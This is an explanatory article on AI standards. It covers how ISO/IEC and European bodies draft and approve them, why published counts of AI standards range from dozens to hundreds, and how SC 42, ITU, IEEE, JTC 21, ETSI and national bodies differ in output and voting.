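# AI Standards: How Many Exist, Who Issues Them, and Whether They Can Govern AI

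## What a standard is and how one is made

AI standards are published documents that set out common terms, methods or rules for people who build, test, buy or run artificial intelligence systems. Many of the best known come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva-based organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their European counterparts are the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Professional associations and industry groups also write standards. ISO and IEC write their AI standards by the same procedure as their much older standards for screw threads, shipping containers and electrical plugs.

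ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that its makers agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. It provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Its aim, according to the drafting rules in Directives Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2021), is the best achievable order in a given context. This definition excludes a specification that one company writes for its own engineers, since no recognised body has approved it. It also excludes a list of features drawn up for a single purchase.

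Under the same drafting rules, a standard is voluntary unless something outside it, such as a law or a contract that refers to it, requires people to follow it. The rules also bar drafters from writing legal or contractual requirements into the text.

### Standards and other kinds of rule

A legislature passes a law, and courts enforce it against everyone it covers. A regulation is usually a binding rule that a government body makes under a law. In the European Union, "regulation" also means a kind of law that applies directly in every member state, such as the EU AI Act. Trade lawyers call a binding product rule a "technical regulation". Compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory, while compliance with a standard is voluntary, according to teaching material on trade law from the Jean Monnet Program (2025). A voluntary standard stays voluntary until a regulatory authority refers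 to it, according to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*. The EU does this through harmonised standards, which it commissions to support particular laws.

Codes of practice are easier to confuse with standards, because they too are often voluntary and detailed. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes codes of conduct and guidelines as norms of behaviour for a particular group, sometimes with advice on how to comply with a law. One example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. National standards bodies did not draft it or vote on it, and the paper treats it as an interim measure until formal standards are available.

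A company policy, such as an AI developer's own safety framework, commits only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it at any time. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It does not set a passing score, but a standard could require a developer to run the benchmark and reach a given score.

### Document types, and the word "shall"

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, and people outside the field often call all of them standards. The documents differ in what they may contain and how much agreement they need.

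| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Approval | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Vote of all national bodies | No fixed limit |
| Technical Specification | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting | No fixed limit |
| Publicly Available Specification | Yes | Simple majority of participating members voting | Six years at most |
| Technical Report | No | Simple majority of participating members voting | No fixed limit |
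| International Workshop Agreement | The workshop decides its content | Consensus of the workshop's registered participants | Six years at most |

A committee publishes a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or when a draft lacks the support to become a full standard. Two Technical Specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. A committee publishes a Publicly Available Specification to meet an urgent market need, and may adopt an outside organisation's text to do so. A Technical Report only provides information, which might be a description of the state of the art or the results of a survey. An organisation cannot comply with a Technical Report because it contains no requirements.

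Workshop agreements differ most from the normal procedure. Any organisation may register for the workshop without being appointed by its national body, and the participants' consensus is enough to publish the text unless an affected party appeals. Directives Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for committee work, does ask the organisers to seek a broad and balanced range of participants.

In a standard, the verb determines how binding each sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as an objectively verifiable criterion that a user has to meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that one course of action is particularly suitable but others remain open. "May" gives permission and "can" expresses a possibility. Drafters reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as the laws of nature or of a particular country.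 A firm that keeps no test records fails a clause that reads "the organisation shall record every test", but it can still claim conformance if the clause reads "the organisation should record every test". A document written entirely with "should" is guidance and contains no requirements that an auditor could fail a firm for not meeting.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that CEN and CENELEC use the same vocabulary. The verbs apply to quite different things in different standards. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan distinguishes standards that set objectives for an organisation, such as the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, from those that set targets for some aspect of the AI system itself.

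Two further drafting rules limit what a standard can require. First, drafters should specify performance rather than design wherever possible. ISO/IEC give the example of a table, for which a strength and stability test is preferable to a demand for four wooden legs. Second, drafters may include only requirements that can be verified. This rules out phrases like "sufficiently strong" and any claim about a product's reliability that no known test could check in a reasonably short time.

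### From proposal to publication

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have run their technical work under one set of rules. The new edition of the rules replaces the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and their joint committee on information technology, the parent of their AI committee (ISO, 2026). The procedure below follows that edition.

Each national body chooses its role in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote and contributes to meetings. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment. A national body that takes neither role can still vote on the two late drafts, at the enquiry and approval stages. Each country has one vote in joint ISO and IEC committees.

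A hypothetical standard on testing AI systems that summarise medical records would start as a proposal from a national body or another entitled proposer, such as a committee or a recognised partner organisation. The proposal includes at least an outline of the text and nominates a project leader. The P-members normally have twelve weeks to vote, though the chair can cut this to eight, and a "no" vote without a stated reason does not count. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve it and at least five of the approving members promise experts, or at least four in a committee with fewer than 17 P-members.

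A working group then writes the working draft. Its members are mostly experts appointed by the P-members, but they act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. Countries do not vote at this stage. The group revises the draft until its members reach consensus.

The text next goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. National bodies have eight to sixteen weeks to comment, the committee must respond to every comment, and further drafts may follow. Most of the debate about technical content is supposed to happen at this stage. The chair may skip the stage in cooperation with the secretariat and the project's leaders, and according to ISO this no longer needs a committee decision. The rules advise against skipping it where that could compromise consensus or quality.

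At the enquiry stage, every national body in the organisation has twelve weeks to vote. ISO expects its members to show the draft to the widest possible range of people in their own countries and to base their vote on the comments. To pass, the draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

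Votes from countries outside the committee can get a draft through the second test when it would otherwise fail. Suppose only the 30 P-members vote on the medical-records draft, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft passes the first test with 70% but fails the second, because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 9 in 40, or 22.5%, and the draft passes, even though those countries may have had no part in writing it. The draft would also pass without them if two of the nine objectors had given no technical reasons, because their votes would not count and 7 negative votes in 28 is exactly a quarter.

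A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it either repeats the enquiry vote or issues a final draft. All national bodies vote again on the final draft for six weeks under the same two tests, and nobody can amend its technical content. Once it has passed, the ISO or IEC central office corrects any remaining errors and publishes the standard within six weeks. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to twelve months.

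Under ISO's older public guide to voting, a proposal needed a simple majority and the final vote lasted two months. The 2026 rules have replaced both figures. Other standards bodies arrange the steps differently, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service on AI standards, identifies six broad stages they all share, beginning with a proposal and a draft by subject experts.

### What consensus means

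The stages before the formal votes rely on consensus, which does not require unanimity. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached by a process that tries to take all views into account.

Under ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leadership decides case by case whether opposition is "sustained" and which interests are "concerned". Opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the concerned interests voices it at minuted meetings and maintains it. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed, and sustained opposition explicitly carries no right of veto. If the chair concludes that the rest of the committee still agrees, the objection is recorded and the work continues. If there is doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle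 the matter, and the objectors can appeal.

So a published standard is a text that most participating countries accepted and that no group the leadership considered important was able to stop. That is meaningful agreement, but it does not show that every affected group took part or that the experts thought the content was the best available.

### How texts move between levels

A national standards body sets up a mirror committee to help decide how its country will vote on international standards. This group follows the work of a particular international or European committee and forms the national position on its drafts. Its members may include companies, researchers, public officials and consumer groups. ISO and IEC make national bodies responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in their country, and encourage them to abstain from voting when they lack a national consensus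 or expert input.

Members of ISO and IEC may republish any international document as a national standard, and drafters must write each text so that a country or region can adopt it unchanged. Adoption is optional at the international level, so a member may ignore a standard it voted for.

European rules are stricter. The members of CEN and CENELEC, which include the national bodies of all EU countries and several neighbours, have to publish every European Standard as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. They also stop national work on a subject while a European Standard on it is being prepared. However, they may keep national standards that conflict with a European technical specification.

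Two agreements connect the European bodies to the international ones. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 lets either ISO or CEN lead a project while both vote on the text in parallel. Bisconti and Galisai credit it with reducing divergence between European and global practice. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 does the same for IEC and CENELEC, with a strong preference for doing new work at the international level first.

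The same standard can appear in many catalogues under different names. ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, is called EN ISO 9001 in Europe and DIN EN ISO 9001 in Germany, but its requirements are the same.

A committee can also propose an existing external document as an International Standard if the document fills a recognised gap in the committee's programme. ISO introduced this adoption process with the 2026 rules to replace two older fast routes.

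### Checking conformity and paying for the work

Conformity assessment is any procedure for determining whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Its forms include laboratory testing, certification and the assessment of quality management systems, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Certification is written confirmation by an independent body that the requirements are met. Accreditation is confirmation by an authorised body, usually a national one, that a certifier or laboratory is competent. ISO and IEC write standards for all three activities, but ISO does not issue certificates, so a company with an "ISO certificate" received it from another organisation.

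Writing standards costs more than the standards bodies' budgets show. ISO/IEC count the experts' time and travel as part of the total cost, and the experts or their employers bear most of that part. The ISO and IEC offices in Geneva get most of their funding from members' dues and the rest largely from sales. ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standards and sell copies, and national bodies also sell copies and pay royalties to Geneva. CEN and CENELEC leave sales to their national members, many of which depend on them for an important part of their income, alongside membership fees, training and government grants. Some national bodies, including BSI in Britain, also run certification businesses.

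The International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency) and the European telecommunications body ETSI are funded largely by contributions from their members, and they let anyone download most of their standards for free. But a reader who wants to know exactly what a typical ISO or IEC standard requires has to buy it.

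## How many AI standards exist, and why the counts differ

Nobody keeps an official register of AI standards. In mid-2026 the largest public inventory had more than 870 entries, while the main international committee for AI had published about 44 documents. Neither figure is wrong. Inventories differ in how they count drafts, reports, republished texts and standards that only touch on AI, and some of these choices can halve or double a total.

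### The main inventories

The largest is the *AI Standards Exchange Database*, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) runs with ISO, IEC and others. It covers more than 870 standards and related technical publications, some still in development. ISO, IEC and ITU proposed the database in October 2024, in response to a United Nations call for an exchange of information about AI standards, and presented it on 11 July 2025. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, it began with over 700 documents from ISO, IEC, ITU, the engineers' association IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols.

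An increase of about 170 entries in a year may include older AI documents as well as new ones. Standards bodies submit their own entries, and others may ask to join, according to ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions*. A new contributor can add years of older work at once.

The British AI Standards Hub opened in October 2022, and its database has grown from about 300 entries to more than 500. The hub's *Standards Database* still gave that total, which includes drafts, in April 2026. The website has since closed while the National Physical Laboratory and BSI take over leadership from the Alan Turing Institute, and the hub expects to reopen soon. A similar Canadian database of AI and data standards had 420 entries in 2025, according to Casovan.

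Two other surveys are useful guides to the field but do not give a comparable total. One is *Report of TWG AI*, a landscape of AI standards that the EU-funded project StandICT.eu published in 2021 as a snapshot of a deliberately inclusive database. The report has chapters on documents from the European Parliament, the G20 and the World Economic Forum, and one on proprietary documents. Its first two entries are a roadmap from CEN and CENELEC and a white paper from ETSI, neither of which is a standard.

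The newer survey is an "environmental scan" from March 2026 by ASCET, a programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with the standards body ASTM International. The scan covers existing standards, strategy documents and gaps, such as the lack of standards on the origin of data. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) summarises it without giving a total, and ASCET supplies the full report on request. The summary gives two examples of influential work, the ISO/IEC AI committee's output and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary guidance from a government agency, so a strict count of consensus standards would exclude it.

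Governments publish totals too. China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). In November, the Chinese market regulator said China had also led the development of 78 international AI standards. People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides these into 29 on general matters, such as data governance, and 49 for particular industries. The 78 measure Chinese influence, and adding them to a world total would cause double counting because international catalogues already include such standards.

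Academic work has not filled the gap. In the thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) analysed 436 ethics charters, in which companies, governments and other groups set out principles for AI. The figure is therefore not a count of AI standards. Gornet also built a database of standards, but it covers only fairness.

### The output of the main committees

The best series of counts over time is for SC 42, the subcommittee that ISO and IEC created for AI in 2017. ISO publishes a list of the subcommittee's documents. The Luxembourg government has recorded the subcommittee's totals in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2025) and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). iTeh, an online shop for standards, gives another figure in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

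| Date | Published | In progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 | 22 | ISO |
| November 2025 | 39 | 49 | Portail Qualité |
| Spring 2026 | 45 | Not given | iTeh |
| Mid-2026 | 43 | 49 | ISO |
| July 2026 | 44 | 48 | Portail Qualité |

The number of documents SC 42 has published rose about sevenfold in five and a half years, and the number about AI itself rose even faster. iTeh lists the documents from newest to oldest, and five of the six oldest concern big data, meaning the handling of very large datasets. SC 42 had therefore apparently published only one document about AI by December 2020, a report on trustworthiness. By mid-2026 it had published 37, plus six on big data.

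The three totals for 2026 differ slightly. ISO's 43 and 49 add up to 92, as do Portail Qualité's 44 and 48, so the publication of a single document would explain the difference. That document may be a report on benchmarking, which ISO's list still labelled "under development" although it had reached the publication stage. The iTeh shop's figure of 45 is harder to explain, but it may include some texts twice, since iTeh offers the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in two English versions.

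ISO gives a fourth figure for 2026 on its page about SC 42, where it credits the committee with 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The committee has not published that many standards, so the figure presumably includes drafts.

According to Portail Qualité, JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, had published 15 documents and had 27 in progress in November 2025. By July 2026 it had published 18 and had 35 in progress. Adding its 18 to SC 42's 44 would count some texts twice, because JTC 21 also publishes European versions of SC 42 documents. One such document, listed in Genorma's standards catalogue, *Standards search*, is a specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning.

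### Standards about AI and standards useful for AI

AI-specific standards are about AI itself, while AI-enabling standards cover related subjects that matter for AI, such as data, cybersecurity or software engineering. The AI Standards Hub includes both, but it shares only published, AI-specific standards with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Casovan notes that the British and Canadian totals both include data, privacy and cybersecurity standards written for other purposes, although many of the entries are specific to AI.

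Of the ten entries at the top of the Hub's list in April 2026, eight had descriptions. Four of the eight were mainly about AI: explaining the behaviour of AI systems, preventing harm from generative AI, auditing AI systems continuously and using AI in medical laboratories. The other four covered data sharing between organisations, communication networks on building sites, digital transformation in outsourcing firms and how smart cities respond to public health emergencies. Eight entries are far too few to estimate the share of AI-specific standards in the whole database, but they show that a large inventory can contain many texts that few readers would call AI standards.

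There is good reason to count some older standards that are not specific to AI. A hospital that installs an AI system to read scans has to protect patient data and keep the software secure, and older standards on those subjects apply to it as much as the new AI standards do. An inventory limited to AI-specific standards would be incomplete for the hospital's compliance officer.

AI-enabling standards have no natural boundary. Nearly every standard for software, data or electronics is useful to someone building AI, so careful compilers will disagree about which ones to count. IEEE's portfolio on AI and autonomous systems includes a standard for augmented-reality training and a 2010 standard on diagnostic software for test equipment. The 2010 standard has "artificial intelligence" in its title, but it comes from a period when the term mostly meant something else. Even SC 42's own list is mixed,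 with six documents on big data.

### Drafts, reports and new editions

Many inventories count drafts as well as published standards. This helps companies that want to comment on a standard before it is final, but a draft may change a great deal or never be published. Including drafts more than doubles the total on ISO's list for its committee SC 42.

Counts also depend on which types of document are included. ITU's database includes national and international standards, technical reports, specifications, technical papers, guides and "other publications". Of the 41 SC 42 documents for which iTeh gives a type, 22 are standards, 6 are technical specifications and 13, nearly a third, are technical reports, which cannot contain requirements. The standards often contain mainly guidance or definitions. Only four of the 41 descriptions mention setting requirements, though other documents may contain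 some.

Amendments and new editions add entries without adding subjects. ISO's mid-2026 list has three rows for one collection of AI use cases: a withdrawn edition from 2021, the current edition and a planned replacement. ISO/IEC 25059, which defines the qualities used to judge an AI system, has two rows because SC 42 is revising it. Four more rows are amendments to two basic standards, one on AI terminology and one on machine learning.

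The whole list can be reduced step by step:

| What to count in ISO's list for SC 42 | Number |
|---|---|
| Every row | 93 |
| Distinct documents, without the withdrawn edition, four amendments and four replacement editions | 84 |
| Published documents only | 43 |
| Published documents on AI, without the six on big data | 37 |
| Of these, standards and technical specifications, going by iTeh's labels | At least 25 |

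So counts of one committee's list can range from 25 to 93 without any mistake. The 93 is a minimum because two of the 37 documents are not among those iTeh labels.

A committee can also change its total by reorganising its work. In November 2025 JTC 21 had a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026 it had split this into three drafts, one for each subject. Its programme grew by eight projects over those months, and the split accounts for two of them.

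### How compilers find their entries

The quickest way to count AI standards is a keyword search. Searching for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the titles of SC 42's 43 published documents would find 38 and miss five on big data. The same search would also find IEEE's 2010 standard for test equipment. Searching descriptions as well as titles brings in more doubtful cases. For example, the guideline on building-site networks in the British database lists AI-supported monitoring of construction progress among technologies that need a good connection.

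Expert selection can remove such cases, but the result depends on the experts' purpose, and it takes much more work. StandICT.eu had help from standards specialists and the European Commission's research centre, but its editors still warned that errors remained. For example, on the first page of the listings, the abstract under the European roadmap describes recommendations to "federal agencies", so it evidently belongs to an American document.

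ITU leaves much of the selection to the standards bodies, which know their own catalogues best. But these bodies also have an interest in appearing active in AI, and they may differ on what counts as an AI standard. ITU plans to have a committee of contributors oversee the content and the information each entry must include, which could make the entries more consistent.

### How one text becomes many entries

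Republication inflates totals more than any other practice. For example, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 25059 in 2023. CEN and CENELEC then adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024, which the AI Standards Hub lists separately. The national bodies of all 27 EU countries must then republish it.

The text therefore produces at least 29 catalogue entries:

1 international + 1 European + 27 national = 29

The real number is higher, since CEN and CENELEC also have members outside the EU and countries elsewhere may republish the international version. Once the revised edition has gone through the same steps, a catalogue that keeps old editions will have at least 58 entries for what most people would call one standard. If CEN and CENELEC turned all 37 of SC 42's published documents on AI into European Standards, there would be 1,073 entries at 29 per document, more than in ITU's whole database.

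ISO/IEC 42001 can be counted more than once in the same way. ISO lists it once, but each country that republishes it adds an entry under a national number. Adoption as a European Standard would add one European entry and at least 27 national ones. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has met one set of requirements, however many entries a catalogue has for it.

General inventories include some national versions but rarely all of them. The ten British entries from April 2026 included two drafts from Denmark's standards body and an Australian and New Zealand version of an ISO/IEC specification. National registers also repeat documents listed elsewhere. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, from Latvia's standards body, LVS, lists that committee's documents again, some under their French titles.

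Translations can have a similar effect. China has issued 15 of its national AI standards in foreign-language editions and is preparing 78 for translation into 12 languages, according to a newspaper report by 付 (2026), *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*. These 78 national standards are separate from the 78 international standards that China says it has led. Translating all 78 national standards into all 12 languages would produce 936 new editions without adding any standards.

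### Which number answers which question

ITU's total of more than 870 is the most useful figure for seeing what material exists, because it is the broadest and most recent and includes drafts and reports. But it is a poor measure of how many rules AI developers face. The British and Canadian totals are similarly useful for people who also want standards on data and security.

The main international committee had 44 published documents in July 2026, which is the right figure for its output. ISO's slightly earlier list had 37 published documents about AI itself, and at least 25 of those were of a type that may contain requirements. The same list had 41 drafts that were neither amendments nor replacements for existing documents, which is the figure to use for upcoming work.

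No inventory counts the distinct, published, AI-specific standards worldwide, which is the number people usually want when they ask how many AI standards exist. The OECD's catalogue applies two of these three criteria, taking only published and AI-specific entries from the British database, but the announcement of that arrangement gave no total. The firm minimum is 42, made up of SC 42's 37 documents and five that JTC 21 wrote itself, including a quality management standard for the EU AI Act. This count excludes everything from IEEE, ITU, ETSI and the national bodies.

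An upper estimate, based partly on guesswork, is about 600 published standards, before removing AI-enabling standards and duplicates. About 400 of the 870 entries in ITU's database would be published if the share were the same as in SC 42's programme, a little under half. China's national standards could add up to 200, assuming that all are published and none repeats an international text. The actual number could be higher, because other countries also have national standards and ITU's contributors may have published more than half of their entries.

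The evidence does not support a range much narrower than 42 to about 600 standards, though the true figure is probably in the low hundreds. Inventories would allow a more precise estimate if they recorded whether each entry is about AI and whether it is an original or a republication.

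## Which bodies issue AI standards

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and IEEE. In Europe, JTC 21 republishes many of SC 42's texts and writes others to support EU law, while ETSI focuses on telecommunications networks and the security of AI. National bodies vote on the drafts of SC 42 and JTC 21. Some also write their own AI standards, and China's appears to write the most.

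| Body | Who approves its texts | AI documents, including drafts | Share of 870 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | 92 | 11% | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems |
| ITU's standards sector (ITU-T) | Governments, with companies taking part | 270 to 400 | 31–46% | F.748.44, benchmarks for foundation models |
| IEEE Standards Association | Individuals or organisations | Over 100 | 12% | IEEE 7001, transparency of autonomous systems |
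| JTC 21 | National bodies, weighted by country size | 53 | 6% | EN 18286, quality management for the EU AI Act |
| ETSI | Companies and other direct members; national bodies for European Standards | No official total | – | EN 304 223, security of AI systems |
| China's national committees | Government standards authority | Nearly 200 | – | GB/T 45654, security of generative AI services |

Each percentage is a body's own count divided by the 870 entries in the shared database that ITU runs. The percentages are approximate because the counts date from different months and the database may omit some documents.

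ITU's range is wide because its officials have given two different figures. In *ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T)*, Restivo (2025) put the number of AI standards and technical reports, published or in development, at more than 400. A month later, ITU's deputy secretary-general gave figures of about 70 published standards and more than 200 in development, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *AI in the Service of Society Through International Standards*. The gap may exist because only the higher figure explicitly includes technical reports. Even by the lower figure, ITU has published more AI standards than SC 42 has published documents of any kind.

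### SC 42

SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, and first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 from the beginning, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027.

The AI committee, SC 42, had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, according to ISO. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members and 26 observers as of September 2025, with developing countries making up about a third of the total. It also reports more than 800 experts. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports over 4,500 experts and more than 3,600 published standards for JTC 1 as a whole. If both committees count experts in the same way, SC 42 has more than a sixth of JTC 1's experts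 but little more than 1% of its published standards.

Fewer national bodies attend meetings than hold membership. The host of the April 2026 plenary expected more than 35 national bodies, about half of the total, and over 250 experts, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Although observers have no duty to attend and experts can work by video call between plenaries, many member countries probably contribute little to the drafting.

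Five working groups write most of the texts:

| Group | Convenor's country, 2025 | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational standards | Ireland | Terminology (ISO/IEC 22989), AI management systems (42001) |
| Data | United States | Data quality (5259 series) |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland | Risk management (23894), controllability (8200) |
| Use cases and applications | Japan | Collected use cases (24030), life cycle of AI systems (5338) |
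| Computational approaches | China | Measuring the performance of machine learning (4213) |

In addition to its own five groups, SC 42 shares six active joint groups with other committees. They cover testing, health care, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment and finance. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of ensuring that a machine's protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when needed.

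In 2025, ISO and IEC published two standards that complement ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that certify others to 42001. A related draft, ISO/IEC 42007, offers a framework for designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. National bodies could collect comments on the draft until 3 November 2026, according to *International Standards on AI*, a page from the international organisation for legal metrology (OIML).

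Other current projects include a series on testing AI systems and work on reporting AI incidents. The group on computational approaches lists a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can.

SC 42's number of active projects has grown while its rate of publication has slowed. The committee had 20 published documents in October 2023, according to its *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024), and 32 a year later, according to its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). It published eight more in the following year and about four in the ten months to July 2026. Active projects rose from 39 to 61 between 2023 and 2025. The 61 probably include preliminary projects, since Luxembourg's government recorded only 49 in progress two months later.

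### ITU and IEEE, and who gets a vote

ITU has 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong to it, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Its standards sector, ITU-T, calls its standards Recommendations. ITU-T has no counterpart to SC 42 and spreads its AI work across ten study groups, whose subjects include security, future networks, multimedia and smart cities.

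Much of this work concerns telecommunications. One Recommendation from January 2026, Q.4081, defines how operators should monitor AI systems that manage traffic and detect faults in their networks, according to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* (2026). But ITU's multimedia series goes well beyond networks. Among the titles that the AI Standards Hub lists are texts on detecting drivers' behaviour, generating code, benchmarking foundation models and evaluating AI agents. (Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many uses.)

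IEEE is based in the United States but has members worldwide. In a July 2025 press release, it put its portfolio at more than 100 AI-related standards (IEEE, 2025). Its early AI work focused on ethics. According to the European Commission's rolling plan for standardisation in information technology, an initiative IEEE launched in 2016 produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations by over 700 volunteers.

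IEEE then turned some of these ideas into standards. Ziegler (2020), in *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, found 14 IEEE working groups in 2019, each writing a single standard, and none had finished. Their subjects included algorithmic bias, employers' data on their staff, and how autonomous machines can fail safely. In 2021, IEEE published two of the best-known resulting standards, IEEE 7000, which describes a process for handling ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001, which sets testable levels of transparency. Under IEEE 7001, for example, a care robot might have to be able to explain to its user why it just did something.

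These organisations differ most in who can vote. In SC 42, each country has one vote, regardless of size. A company can send experts to the working groups through a national body, or through several if it has offices in several countries, but it cannot vote on the draft. In ITU, companies join directly and take part in approving most technical Recommendations, while governments decide on texts with regulatory implications. IEEE holds some ballots among individuals and others among organisations. In both, at least 75% of the ballot group must return a vote and at least 75% of those voting must approve.

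Suppose an AI company has 20 engineers who want a standard to include a certain clause. If all 20 belong to one country's delegation at SC 42, they can argue for the clause in the working group, but they influence at most one national vote. In an IEEE ballot of individuals, they could cast 20 votes, although IEEE's rules on balance stop any one type of interest from dominating the ballot group. In an IEEE ballot of organisations, their employer would have one vote.

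Voting by country protects small states and makes it harder for a few firms to push a text through. It also lets governments, or national bodies close to them, treat a technical draft as a matter of national interest. Direct membership brings in the people who build the technology, but it favours organisations that can afford to take part.

### JTC 21 and ETSI

CEN and CENELEC created the joint committee JTC 21 in 2021, after two roadmaps on AI standards, their own and a German one, recommended European work on the subject. The Danish standards body runs the secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. More than 300 experts from over 20 countries take part. The committee has groups for strategy, operational aspects, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. A team within the strategy group tries to bring in people who do not usually work on standards, and publishes a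 newsletter with help from the European Trade Union Confederation.

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026. It wrote five of them and adopted the other 13 from ISO and IEC, including SC 42's basic standards on AI terminology and on machine learning.

The most important European-written standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It is the first published standard to support the EU AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

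SC 42 had already published a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but JTC 21 chose to write a separate one. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls JTC 21's standard "home-grown" and says it is meant to give presumption of conformity with the Act's article on quality management. An international committee has little reason to follow one jurisdiction's law article by article. JTC 21 can therefore adopt international standards on general topics such as vocabulary or data, but it often needs to write its own where the Act sets specific duties.

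Subjects also move from Europe to the international level. A text of the European Commission's plan from about 2022 lists three of the first subjects that JTC 21 originated itself: conformity assessment, natural language processing and AI-enhanced nudging (using AI to steer people's choices). All three later appeared in SC 42's programme. SC 42 may have taken them up more from its own interest than directly from JTC 21, but the two committees share many members and look for projects to develop together.

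ETSI admits companies, research institutes and public authorities as direct members. About a dozen of its technical groups were working on AI by 2022. Several write specifications for AI that manages telecommunications networks, such as systems that adjust a service when its users' needs change.

ETSI's best-known AI work is on security. In October 2019 it set up a group on securing AI, which has since become a full technical committee. The group covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. It published a description of the problem in 2020, then reports on countermeasures and the supply of training data, all of which were mostly analysis. In 2025, more than five years after setting up the group, ETSI published TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It then developed this into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

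The Commission asked only CEN and CENELEC for standards under the AI Act. ETSI's AI standards can still influence buyers and regulators, but they are outside the Act's main standards programme.

### National bodies

National standards bodies do most of their AI work through the international and European committees. McGarr's *National Standards Bodies in the global AI landscape* describes research by the British body, BSI, on 15 countries, including China, Germany, Canada and the United States. BSI found that a significant number already had policies for taking part in SC 42 and JTC 21, but few had set up a national information service on AI standards like Britain's.

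In the **United States**, various private organisations write national standards. ANSI accredits them and represents the country in ISO. INCITS runs the US mirror committee for SC 42. NIST, the government's standards institute, sends experts to the committees. In 2025 it also began writing "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies can use as a starting point.

The partners in ASCET, the programme of NIST and ASTM International, include ANSI, IEEE, the safety organisation UL Standards & Engagement and the Canada-based CSA Group, according to ANSI. American organisations also write their own AI standards, such as UL 4600, which covers the safety of self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. But the United States has no central list of these standards, and they are hard to separate from international ones because IEEE and ASTM sell theirs worldwide.

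The **United Kingdom** mostly adopts standards written elsewhere. BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after the country left the EU, so it still publishes their standards. It released BS EN 18286, its version of the European standard for the AI Act, on 23 July 2026, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The Act is not British law, but British firms that sell AI systems in the EU can use the standard. BSI also writes a few standards of its own where it sees a gap, such as BS 30440 (2023), on validating AI for health care.

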